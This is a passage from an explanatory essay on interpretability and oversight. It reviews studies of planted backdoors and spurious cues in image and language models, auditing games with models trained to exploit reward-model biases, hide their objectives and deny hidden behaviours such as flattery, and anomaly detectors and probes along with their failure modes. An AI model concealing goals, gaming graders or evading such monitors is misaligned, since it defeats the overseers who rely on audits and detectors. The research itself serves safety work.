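Q(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, so the first term is small if the model is good at predicting right answers. |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the number of bits needed per character. C(y | x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the question or the answer.

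The reason comes from data compression. Suzuki and Wang count an explanation as completely faithful only if a computer can use it to calculate the model's probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. With those probabilities, a standard method can store the answer y in about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the stored answer together form a program that produces y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. The remaining logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

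Suppose the answer is a very large picture, the shortest program that produces it takes 10 million bits, and the model's probabilities allow it to be stored in 2 million. Ignoring the constant, the explanation needs nearly 8 million bits, or about 1.1 million characters at 7 bits each, which is more than anyone could hold in mind. Suzuki and Wang use shortness as a stand-in for readability on the grounds that a readable explanation must be short, though shortness doesn't guarantee it.

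The result is weaker for short answers. A program can always contain the answer itself, so C(y | x) is never much larger than the answer. The inequality therefore never requires the explanation of a one-page reply to be much longer than a page. A classifier that picks one of 1,000 classes gives a 10-bit answer, so the inequality sets no useful minimum length for the explanation of a single decision. The limit is stricter for an explanation of the whole model, because it must work for a long list of questions at once and the inequality can apply to the entire list.

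No algorithm can compute C(y | x) in general either, so nobody can check directly whether a given task is complex enough for the limit to matter. Suzuki and Wang think language and image generation are complex enough, partly because programs were poor at generating text until very large models arrived. That is a reasonable guess, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

An overseer rarely needs to reproduce every probability. The statement "It never sends patient data outside the hospital" leaves out nearly everything about a model but could be what the overseer needs to know. The theorem doesn't rule out such short, true statements, and the paper that proves it recommends explaining only the parts that matter for a given use. But it is hard to know in advance which parts those are, since an unexpected defect may lie in the rest.

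### Are single neurons readable after all?

Some recent evidence suggests that the parts of a network are easier to understand than the problems with autoencoders imply. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In a 2023 study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

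Cammarata argues that many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs come from how it developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it mixed unrelated things. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included, and Cammarata warns against treating them as precise.

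Other teams report similar results. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) concludes that neurons are sparse, that people can describe them concisely, and that the descriptions predict their activity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. If neurons work as well as learned features, some of the features that looked like noise in Gemma probably reflect a poor decomposition rather than an alien concept in the model.

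Shone and Dunlap show that an automatic description can make an understandable neuron look confusing. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both when the model is asked about a password-cracking program and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). The automatic description leaves out this connection because it is based on what activates the neuron. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

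This is good evidence against assuming that an unexplained part has no human meaning, but weaker evidence that people can explain a model's behaviour. In a model with a million neurons, each with a positive and a negative side, 2% to 4% of the sides would still be 40,000 to 80,000 that nobody understands. Even a full set of labels would not explain a cue made up of thousands of weak contributions, such as the small overlaps that adversarial perturbations can exploit.

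The number of neurons involved is also a problem, because inneratom-ai found that it grows with the size of the model. For this count, inneratom-ai let each model's prediction error rise by 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues had measured that same rise when they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer of one Qwen model. The 2.9% is an average, so the neurons removed could include some that matter a great deal on rare inputs.

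Critics doubt the larger claim too. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things, since researchers can know what most parts respond to without knowing how they work together. Older image networks may also differ from current language models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that, in the image classifier AlexNet, combinations of neurons gave more complete and understandable explanations than single neurons.

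testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one aim of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone runs into it. Labels based on ordinary text may not help much with that. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second use for tornadoes, and a sample with no tornadoes in it would support the label "Colorado" perfectly well.

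Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now focuses on work likely to help safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't express and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's main reason is urgency, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

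## Can people who rely on explanations catch a defect nobody had in mind?

An explanation can leave a lot out and still lead an overseer to the defect that matters. To find out how often this happens, researchers plant a defect in a model, give people explanations of it, and see whether they notice anything wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with image classifiers in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a tag a hospital puts on its X-rays.

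### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The researchers trained models to estimate age group from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. To make a defective model, they added a spurious signal to the training images of one class. One signal was a hospital's initials, which they put on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The others were a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background.

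To check that each model depended on its signal, they then added the signal to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer changed to the signal's class. They considered a model defective if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

The study tested three kinds of explanation. A heat map marks the pixels that most influenced an answer. A concept score measures how much the model's prediction of a class depends on a concept, such as the wrist or a hospital tag, that the user chooses and illustrates with example images. A ranking of training examples lists the training images that most affect how the model handles a given image.

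The researchers scored how similar two heat maps look. A score of 1 means identical, anything above 0.75 is high, and 0.2 to 0.4 is weak. The table shows the scores for hand X-rays, with the range across four ways of computing a heat map.

| What the score compares | Best result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal known: defective model's map and an ideal map that marks only the signal | High | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
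| Signal unknown: defective and sound models' maps, on images without the signal | Low | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| False alarm: sound and defective models' maps, on images with the signal | Low | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |

If an engineer already suspected the tag and looked at an X-ray that had one, the heat map would usually highlight it. But heat maps of sound models often highlighted the tag too, so the engineer might reject a good model. The method that highlighted the tag best, with a score of 0.81, also produced the most similar maps for sound and defective models.

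Blur was much harder. Even on blurred images, the maps of models that depended on the blur had little in common with the ideal map. (An appendix table gives much higher scores for blur on what seems to be the same measure under another name, so the exact figures are less certain than the general conclusion.)

The scores for unknown signals are harder to interpret. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so the maps from the defective and sound models did look different. But an engineer with only one model has no sound model to compare it with, and the score doesn't show how much the maps of two sound models would differ.

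Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, they found no significant difference between defective and sound models. One existing method cuts images into segments and tests each segment, so nobody has to choose the concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

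Someone could find all three signals using the rankings of training examples, but only by choosing an image that contained the signal and noticing that the top-ranked images contained it too. The rankings could also be falsely reassuring, because more of the top-ranked images came from the correct class when the model was defective, which would normally suggest that it had learned the class well.

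### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals and did not warn the other. The table shows the median ratings.

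| Explanation | No warning, sound model | No warning, defective model | Warning, sound model | Warning, defective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the defective model. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated it 3, the middle of the scale and one point lower than the sound model. They may have felt some doubt, but the researchers conclude that no method was effective for people without a warning. Training examples made people less confident in both models, which doesn't help them tell the models apart.

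### Evidence that people can't see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply by Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), claims in its full title that some of these explanations "may be effective" after all. The reply first questions the similarity scores. On the measure for unknown signals, where lower is better, an ideal heat map scored 0.991 and pure random noise scored 0.996. Because these scores are so close, the measure is weak evidence about explanations that fall between the two.

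Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human viewer with a classifier. It receives an explanation of a single answer and predicts whether the model that gave it is defective, so its accuracy shows how much information about the defect the explanation contains. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The models' task was to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes, and the planted signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise.

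With heat maps, the classifier was right 98.7% to 100% of the time on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, depending on the signal, and 71.7% to 83.1% of the time on flat shapes. With influential training examples, it was right 67.5% to 88.7% of the time across both sets of pictures, and with a method that extracts concepts, it was right 56.9% to 74.4% of the time.

With the three-dimensional shapes, heat maps revealed the defect even when the picture had no planted signal and belonged to a class unrelated to that signal. Detection was still at least 98.4% accurate, although the researchers saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person. Dependence on a spurious signal apparently also changes how a model handles unrelated pictures.

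This is good evidence that explanations contain more information than people get from them, but an overseer could hardly use the method on an unknown defect. For each signal, the researchers trained 100 defective models and 100 sound ones. They trained the classifier on 70 of each, with the correct labels, and tested it on the rest, so it had already been trained on 70 models with the same defect. An overseer usually has one model and no collection of similar models with the same defect. Even if the classifier were right, it would show only that something was wrong, without identifying the stripe.

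### Finding hidden triggers in image networks

A person looking for an unknown defect often has no image that sets it off. Casper, Li and colleagues therefore tested tools that generate such images from the network itself (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, 2023). They planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Some triggers were small patches pasted into the picture, some were objects already in the scene, and others were styles applied to the whole picture.

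The tools searched for pictures that would push the network towards the backdoor's answer. Each group of 100 people saw the results from one tool and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The group with the best tool was right 49% of the time. Another group saw the results from all nine tools at once and did not do significantly better.

The researchers also tested 16 heat-map methods on images that already contained a patch trigger. Most had trouble beating a simple program that outlines edges.

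A year later, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reported on a contest to do better with the same network, in which one entry set a new record. Between them, the two studies found tools that helped people identify every patch and every object, but none that worked for styles.

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked | Could tools reveal them to people? |
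|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% | Yes |
| Object in the scene | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31% to 43% | Yes |
| Style of the whole picture | Elephant-skin texture makes it answer "ice cream" | 82% to 100% | No |

The styles controlled the network's answer far more reliably than the objects did, yet people could not find the styles. So a strong dependence can still be hard to discover. Both the styles and the blur are spread across much of the picture, as the cue for race in chest X-rays seems to be. A tool that shows where to look, or that draws a small object, is poorly suited to finding such a cue.

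The contest also included four secret triggers. Entrants knew that each was an ordinary object and which answer it made the network give. Five entries made 20 guesses in total, of which 15 were correct, and two entries found all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One wrong guess was "boxing gloves" for the trigger that made the network answer "punching bag". A network without a backdoor might well connect those two, so the tool had probably detected an ordinary association.

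One of the two perfect entries used *TextCAVs* (2024), a method that measures how strongly a class depends on any concept a person types in. Comparing the result with the same measurement on an untampered network filters out ordinary associations. A person can test a hunch quickly this way, but they need a word for the trigger and a comparison network known to be clean.

Casper and colleagues also point out that a generated picture may affect a network through a cue people can't see. If a tool generates a picture that looks like a fork and makes the network answer "cicada", the cause may be the fork or a faint pattern that the viewer doesn't notice. One of their tools therefore searches for real photographs that have the same effect as the generated ones.

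### Audits of language models

In a 2025 test for auditors, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a hidden objective to the model that added chocolate to recipes to get a higher grade. They first trained it on invented documents about a research paper that listed 52 biases in the systems that grade AI answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of those biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor has to find the single objective behind the model's odd habits.

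According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier success at this task depended on access to the training data. They gave the task to AI agents that could question the model and use various tools. Some agents had natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into short descriptions. Anthropic reports that, without the training data, these agents found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without the autoencoders succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

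In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, read descriptions of the model's activations, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". The descriptions did not help agents find more of the habits. They also varied by layer, and those from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive that connected them.

The improvement over other tools is large, but at least 85% of the attempts still failed. The task also favoured the autoencoder, because the part that writes the descriptions started as a copy of the audited model. That part had therefore already learned from the invented documents, and the defect's name appeared many times in them, although its later training did not include them.

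For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing the regulation of AI, and to deny it when asked. Half of the models learned the behaviour from documents that described it, and the other half from conversations that demonstrated it. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

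Using only ordinary conversation, the agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% by having a second model write many varied prompts, without looking inside the model being tested. The best of these tools reached more than 80% on the models trained on documents, but helped much less on those trained on demonstrations.

Tools that read or altered activations showed a similar pattern. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing, but left it at about 34% on the corresponding models trained on demonstrations. The tools were even less useful on models with stronger training against confessing, and some lowered success. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes ignored good evidence from a tool, mistook it for noise or failed to turn it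 into a hypothesis.

Auditors seem to find a defect more easily when the model's training data includes a description of it. A defect that the model learns only from examples is closer to a cue with no name.

### Defects that nobody planted

Developers sometimes use these tools on accidental defects. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in another language, such as Russian or Korean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's activations in five such conversations. The descriptions kept referring to the other language long before the model switched to it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker.

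An explanation helped the researchers trace a defect that no one had designed. They suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

However, the defect was hard to miss, since anyone can notice an answer in Russian. The explanation helped the researchers find only part of the cause. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". References to the foreign language often appeared before any plausible hint in the text. The researchers could therefore describe the behaviour and the faulty training data, but not exactly what in a user's English made the model switch languages.

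Success stories like this one don't show how often the tools help. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using thousands of unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted in the language models. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain the function randomNum(max, min), which adds its second number to a random whole number smaller than the first. In 26 of 30 attempts, the model gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is really 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names were the main cause.

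The researchers then gave another AI model such a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a tool that answers questions about activations than with the conversation alone. This was true for both models under study and all three families of predictor. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Outputs from natural language autoencoders explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

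Karvonen and colleagues left some behaviours out of the main test because they changed for no apparent reason. For instance, after a trivial rewording, the heroine of a story might be called Anna instead of Sarah. The researchers did not expect anyone to predict such a change from a property that readers can currently put into words. Some of these changes may be chance, but a behaviour that depended on a cue that nobody has a name for would look much the same. When the researchers included these behaviours, they still found that the tools gave no help.

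### Planted defects have names

Researchers had named every planted defect before these tests began. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the general public would recognise and left imperceptible ones to other benchmarks. In the audits of language models, another model graded the agent's answer against a written description of the defect. Researchers need some such standard to mark the answers, but finding a spoon, or a preference for chocolate in recipes, doesn't show that anyone could find a pattern that people can't see.

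The failures are more informative, because blur and artistic style are ordinary concepts and people still struggled to find them. They would probably do worse with a faint speckle or a pattern made up of thousands of weak cues, but none of these experiments tested that. A fair test would have to score people on whether they could predict the model's mistakes, because such a defect would have no name to pick from a list.

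### Explanations as predictions

Explanations can still be useful if overseers treat them as claims to test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks measure only what a model gets right, so a model with a sound method and one with a brittle shortcut can get the same score. For example, some language models learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another while reading only one of the two. Researchers discovered this by trial and error. With a reliable account of how the models worked, they might have found it sooner and predicted which new questions the models would get wrong.

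Lee and colleagues set three conditions for using interpretation in this way. A claim about a model must be possible to disprove, hold up when others repeat the analysis or change the inputs, and predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. They think current methods often fall short. In one case, a feature that seemed to control whether a model refused requests in chats did not carry over to ordinary web text.

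The main example is a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor". Suppose a neuron is active whenever the model does this, and every doctor in the examples is a man. The neuron might represent doctors, in which case the model is choosing a gender by profession, or it might represent men, in which case it is not. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors and sentences about men in other jobs would distinguish the two explanations, because a neuron for doctors should be active only on the first set and a neuron for men only on the second.

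A failed prediction can also show that an explanation is incomplete. In the randomNum example, renaming the inputs reduced the errors from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30, so the names account for nearly all of them. If 15 errors had remained, the researchers would have known that something else caused about half of the original errors, even without being able to say what it was. But this only works for failures that occur during testing. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the test, an explanation that leaves it out can pass every check.

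## Can software flag a failure without saying what it is?

Even if no test set off a backdoor, the model's activations may reveal it when the trigger appears in real use. A program called an anomaly detector can compare the activations for each new input with those for a trusted set of inputs, on which people have checked the model's behaviour, and raise an alarm when they differ. The detector needs no description of the defect, so it could in principle catch a failure that depends on a cue nobody can name.

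### The normal reason

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed this approach in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model has but doesn't report.) In the paper's example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In every trusted case, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. In a new case, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The model predicts the swap, and so it correctly predicts that the cameras will go on showing a diamond. Nobody who reads that prediction will object to it, even though the usual reason for it, that the diamond is in the vault, no longer applies.

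The proposal is to find the normal reason for an output on the trusted set, then test whether that reason still accounts for the output on a new input. Standard outlier detection flags strange inputs, but here only unusual processing should raise an alarm. A model may process a strange input in the usual way, or an ordinary-looking one in an unusual way.

A "reason" here is a mathematical account of how the weights produce the output, and no person would have to read it. In 2022 ARC had not adequately defined such an account and thought there was a good chance that finding one for a real model would be impossible. Experimenters therefore use statistical stand-ins, most of which treat an output as normal if the activations that produced it resemble those on the trusted set.

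It's also unclear what should count as the same reason. Suppose a thief brings a new kind of drill and the guards stop him in a new way. The diamond is still there, but the model's reasoning differs from every trusted case, so a detector might raise a false alarm. Conversely, a model that behaved well in testing only because it expected to benefit might later betray its users for the same reason. Christiano hopes that honest and treacherous outputs would still come from different mechanisms inside the model, but this is a conjecture.

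ARC suggests planted backdoors as a first test. Detecting a backdoor as it activates should be far easier than searching a model for an unknown trigger, because the detector receives the input that contains the trigger.

### Measuring distance from normal

A common stand-in is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation x lies from the trusted average μ:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

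The matrix Σ records how much each number in the activation varies over the trusted set and how the numbers vary together. For an activation of just two numbers, a and b, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula becomes

d = √((a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)),

where ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose ρ is 0.9, so the two numbers nearly always rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then lies √(0.2/0.19), or 1.0, from normal, and the point (1, −1) lies √(3.8/0.19), or 4.5. At both points each number is one standard deviation from its average, which is ordinary. Only the combination in (1, −1) is strange. If the numbers follow a bell curve, 59% of normal inputs lie farther out than (1, 1), but only about one in 22,000 lies farther out than (1, −1).

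This works even if neither number means anything to a person. But Σ is hard to estimate. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million separate entries, so researchers with few trusted examples have to simplify it.

### Models that answer differently for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to answer truthfully when the name Alice appeared in the question and to follow a faulty rule when the name was Bob. For addition questions, Bob's rule counts a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high, so 12 + 14 = 36 is correct under that rule. The trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice's name, and the detector then had to tell hard questions with Bob's name from hard questions with Alice's.

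The researchers did not apply the distance to raw activations. At each layer they trained a simple classifier on Alice's easy questions to predict whether the right answer was yes or no, then measured the distance on the list of these classifiers' outputs. The best versions had an average AUC of 0.95 across 11 tasks. (As with the X-ray classifiers, guessing would give 0.5.)

However, every trusted question contained the word "Alice", so a detector could have succeeded by noticing a different name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for truthful characters and 16 for unreliable ones. The trusted set had four of the truthful names, and the test used names the detector had not seen. When the distance was used on one model, Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection as hard or harder on every task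 except modular addition.

They tried many detectors on two models, and none worked on both models and every task. The table shows the detectors' average AUC on four tasks where both models had learned the faulty rule.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Adding numbers | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Judging whether a city has over 30,000 people | 0.91 | 0.49 |
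| Judging whether a review is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors usually did well on arithmetic, but on other tasks they ranged from good to useless. An overseer with a new task could not know in advance how well they would work. Combining several detectors that all read activations would not help much, because they tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. One of them counted the sparse-autoencoder features that were active on an input but never on the trusted set. It needed no feature labels and averaged 0.74 on Llama, the same as the distance.

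The faulty rule happens to give the right answer to some questions. On Mistral, the distance had an AUC of 0.83 for these questions and 0.79 for those the rule gets wrong. This is the behavior ARC proposed, since the detector responds to how the model reaches an answer and not to whether the answer is right. It also means that many alarms would be for correct answers.

### Can trusted examples account for the output?

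*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether a new output depends on the same weights as trusted outputs do, rather than comparing activations. The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model and records how poorly each copy reproduces the original model's answers. If a copy has a damaged wing detector, for instance, its error rises on all ordinary aeroplanes at once. When a backdoor trigger makes the model call a bird an aeroplane, that answer doesn't depend on wings, so the error on that picture rises and falls separately from the error on ordinary aeroplanes.

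The following errors are invented to show the calculation.

| Altered copy | Trusted aeroplane | New aeroplane | Bird with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The errors on the new aeroplane have a correlation of 1 with those on the trusted one, and the errors on the bird have a correlation of 0. The simplest form of the detector averages such correlations over the whole trusted set and raises an alarm if the average is low.

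Keenan and colleagues tested it on 25 combinations of image collections and planted backdoors, with the trigger in 5% of the training images. They scored each defence by

(drop in the backdoor's success − drop in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2,

so doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. Their best version for inputs that arrive one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best existing method averaged 0.83. A score of 0.93 could mean, for example, that the defence cut the backdoor's success by 95 percentage points and cost 9 points of ordinary accuracy.

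These scores are optimistic, because the researchers chose each detector's alarm threshold after seeing which threshold gave the best result. An overseer facing an unknown defect can't do that. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

The results on language models were stronger. In one test, Gemma 2 2B gave a hostile reply whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The new method had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the next best method and 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. But the new method took about 12 seconds per input, compared with 0.1 seconds for the methods that read activations, so the researchers suggest using it to check alarms from a faster detector.

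They also tried a version that compares all the test inputs with one another. On an ordinary image classifier with no backdoor, it distinguished adversarially perturbed images from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.98, depending on the perturbation method. The software thus detected the effect of cues that people can barely see, if at all. But this version needs a batch of inputs, so it can't judge each one as it arrives.

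### Failures that nobody planted

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied AI agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. An agent succeeded if it left the company's database in the right state. In most failures, the agent stopped too early and ended with a fluent, polite message.

The detector learned what was normal from only 64 successful runs. It used a simplified distance that ignores correlations, so it would put (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally far from normal. It scored each run by its most unusual step. Its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.55 for a similar measure based on the conversation's text. A language model that judged whether each run had succeeded did no better than guessing.

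Part of this success comes from the length of the runs, since failing runs tend to have more steps. Counting the steps alone gave an AUC of 0.72. When the researchers removed the effect of the transcript's length, the detector's AUC fell to 0.68. It was 0.62 on failures in which no tool had reported an error.

They also looked for single features that could flag these failures. In one comparison, the distance over the whole activation had an AUC of 0.80, while the best single feature from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary had an AUC of 0.63. An overseer who read feature labels one at a time would have missed most of what the detector used. But they had built the dictionaries from successful runs, so a dictionary that included failures might have contained a better feature.

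### Defects inside the trusted set

An anomaly detector can only find differences from the trusted set. If a defect affects the model throughout that set, the detector will treat it as normal. An ordinary image classifier probably uses non-robust features on many of the photographs it gets right, and chest X-ray networks can detect a patient's race from nearly every image. People can check the answers on such images without noticing these cues. Keenan and colleagues therefore require a trusted set on which both the model's outputs and its mechanisms are sound, which is hard to establish without understanding the mechanisms.

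A few bad examples in the trusted data weaken detection only somewhat. When 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor's trigger, the simplest version's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.93. Naagarajan and Streif report that their detector remained useful when about 30% of its reference runs were unrecognised failures.

The choice of trusted set matters more when a cue is common. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital's tag. If the trusted X-rays come from that hospital, the detector will treat reliance on the tag as normal. If they come from a hospital that uses no tags, it may flag every tagged image. An overseer could therefore try several trusted sets from different places, even without knowing how they differ.

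### Classifiers trained on known failures

An overseer who already has examples of a failure can train a classifier to recognise it from the model's activations. This also requires no explanation of the failure, only examples labelled as bad or not. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses such classifiers to detect when users ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Because the model computes its activations anyway, the classifier uses less than one ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model check each request.

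The classifier and the language model can also work together. The system accepts the classifier's result when the score is very low or very high, and sends the uncertain cases in between, about 8% of the total, to the language model. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars were wide.

Kramár and colleagues found that classifiers trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, and had to redesign the classifiers. A change in the kind of failure can hurt a classifier more than a change in length. Johnston and colleagues trained a classifier to tell common misconceptions from true statements, hoping it would also recognise the faulty rules. On Mistral its average AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.82 for the Mahalanobis distance, which used no examples of errors.

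Labels for the right failures don't always help either. Naagarajan and Streif combined three warning signals with equal weights and got an AUC of 0.859. Using labelled failures to choose the weights raised it only to 0.862, and a classifier trained on activations with labels did worse than the distance. A trained classifier is the natural choice for requests like those in Gemini, where developers know what they want to stop and can collect many examples. If a defect has never been observed, there are no labels for it, and developers can only compare against normal. Both kinds of detector become less reliable when a model has been optimized against them.

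### Grouping errors before naming them

Once people have collected some errors, an algorithm can group them by how similar the model's activations were, so that errors with the same cause tend to end up in the same group. Usually someone then tries to describe each group. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, about half of these descriptions were wrong, but a group can be useful without a description.

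For the model that errs on 200 of 10,000 images, suppose an algorithm finds a region of activations that contains 300 of the images, including 60 of the errors. A person who checked every new image in that region would catch 30% of the errors by checking 3% of the images. This works even if nobody notices that the pictures were taken at dusk. The region can replace a description, although a computer has to apply it.

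The correlations that Keenan and colleagues compute can also separate outputs with different causes. They gave a language model two backdoors with different triggers and replies, then plotted its outputs so that those that depended on the weights in similar ways lay close together. Ordinary outputs and the outputs of each backdoor formed three clusters. An overseer seeing this plot would have reason to suspect two problems before knowing what either was. The researchers could label the points because they already knew the answers, but with real errors someone would have to decide where one cluster ends and another begins.

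### Finding a trait that no reader of the data would notice

Grouping and alarms both work on a model's outputs. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) studies subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though those outputs are unrelated to the trait. The paper's method examines how training changes the student's weights. It finds the trait without anyone guessing what it is, but it doesn't identify the training examples that caused it.

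The suspected teacher generates several datasets for different tasks, such as continuing lists of numbers and summarising news. The researchers train a fresh copy of the same student on each dataset and record how its weights change. They assume that the trait changes the weights by about the same amount every time, while useful skills change them by amounts that vary between datasets. The table shows an invented example with one trait and one skill.

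| Dataset | Change due to the trait | Change due to the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 6 |
| Average | 1 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |
| Average divided by variance | 100 | 1 |

On average the skill changes the weights four times as much as the trait does, so the average change mostly reflects the skill. Dividing by the variance makes the trait's share 100 times as large as the skill's. In practice nobody knows the skill's and the trait's directions in advance, so the method multiplies the average change by S⁻¹, where S is a matrix that describes how the changes vary between datasets. The Mahalanobis distance uses Σ⁻¹ in the same way.

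Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with animal preferences and ten tasks. They computed the direction from nine tasks and tried it on the student trained on the tenth. Subtracting the right amount of it removed the preference with little effect on the task. Subtracting about five to eight times as much as training had added made the student bring up the animal even in response to questions such as what the capital of France is. An overseer could learn what the trait was by exaggerating the change and reading the answers.

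The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find. It needs varied data from a single teacher, and the trait must affect all of that data. The experiments covered only animal preferences in one student model, and the researchers leave traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors, for later work.

### Why most alarms are false

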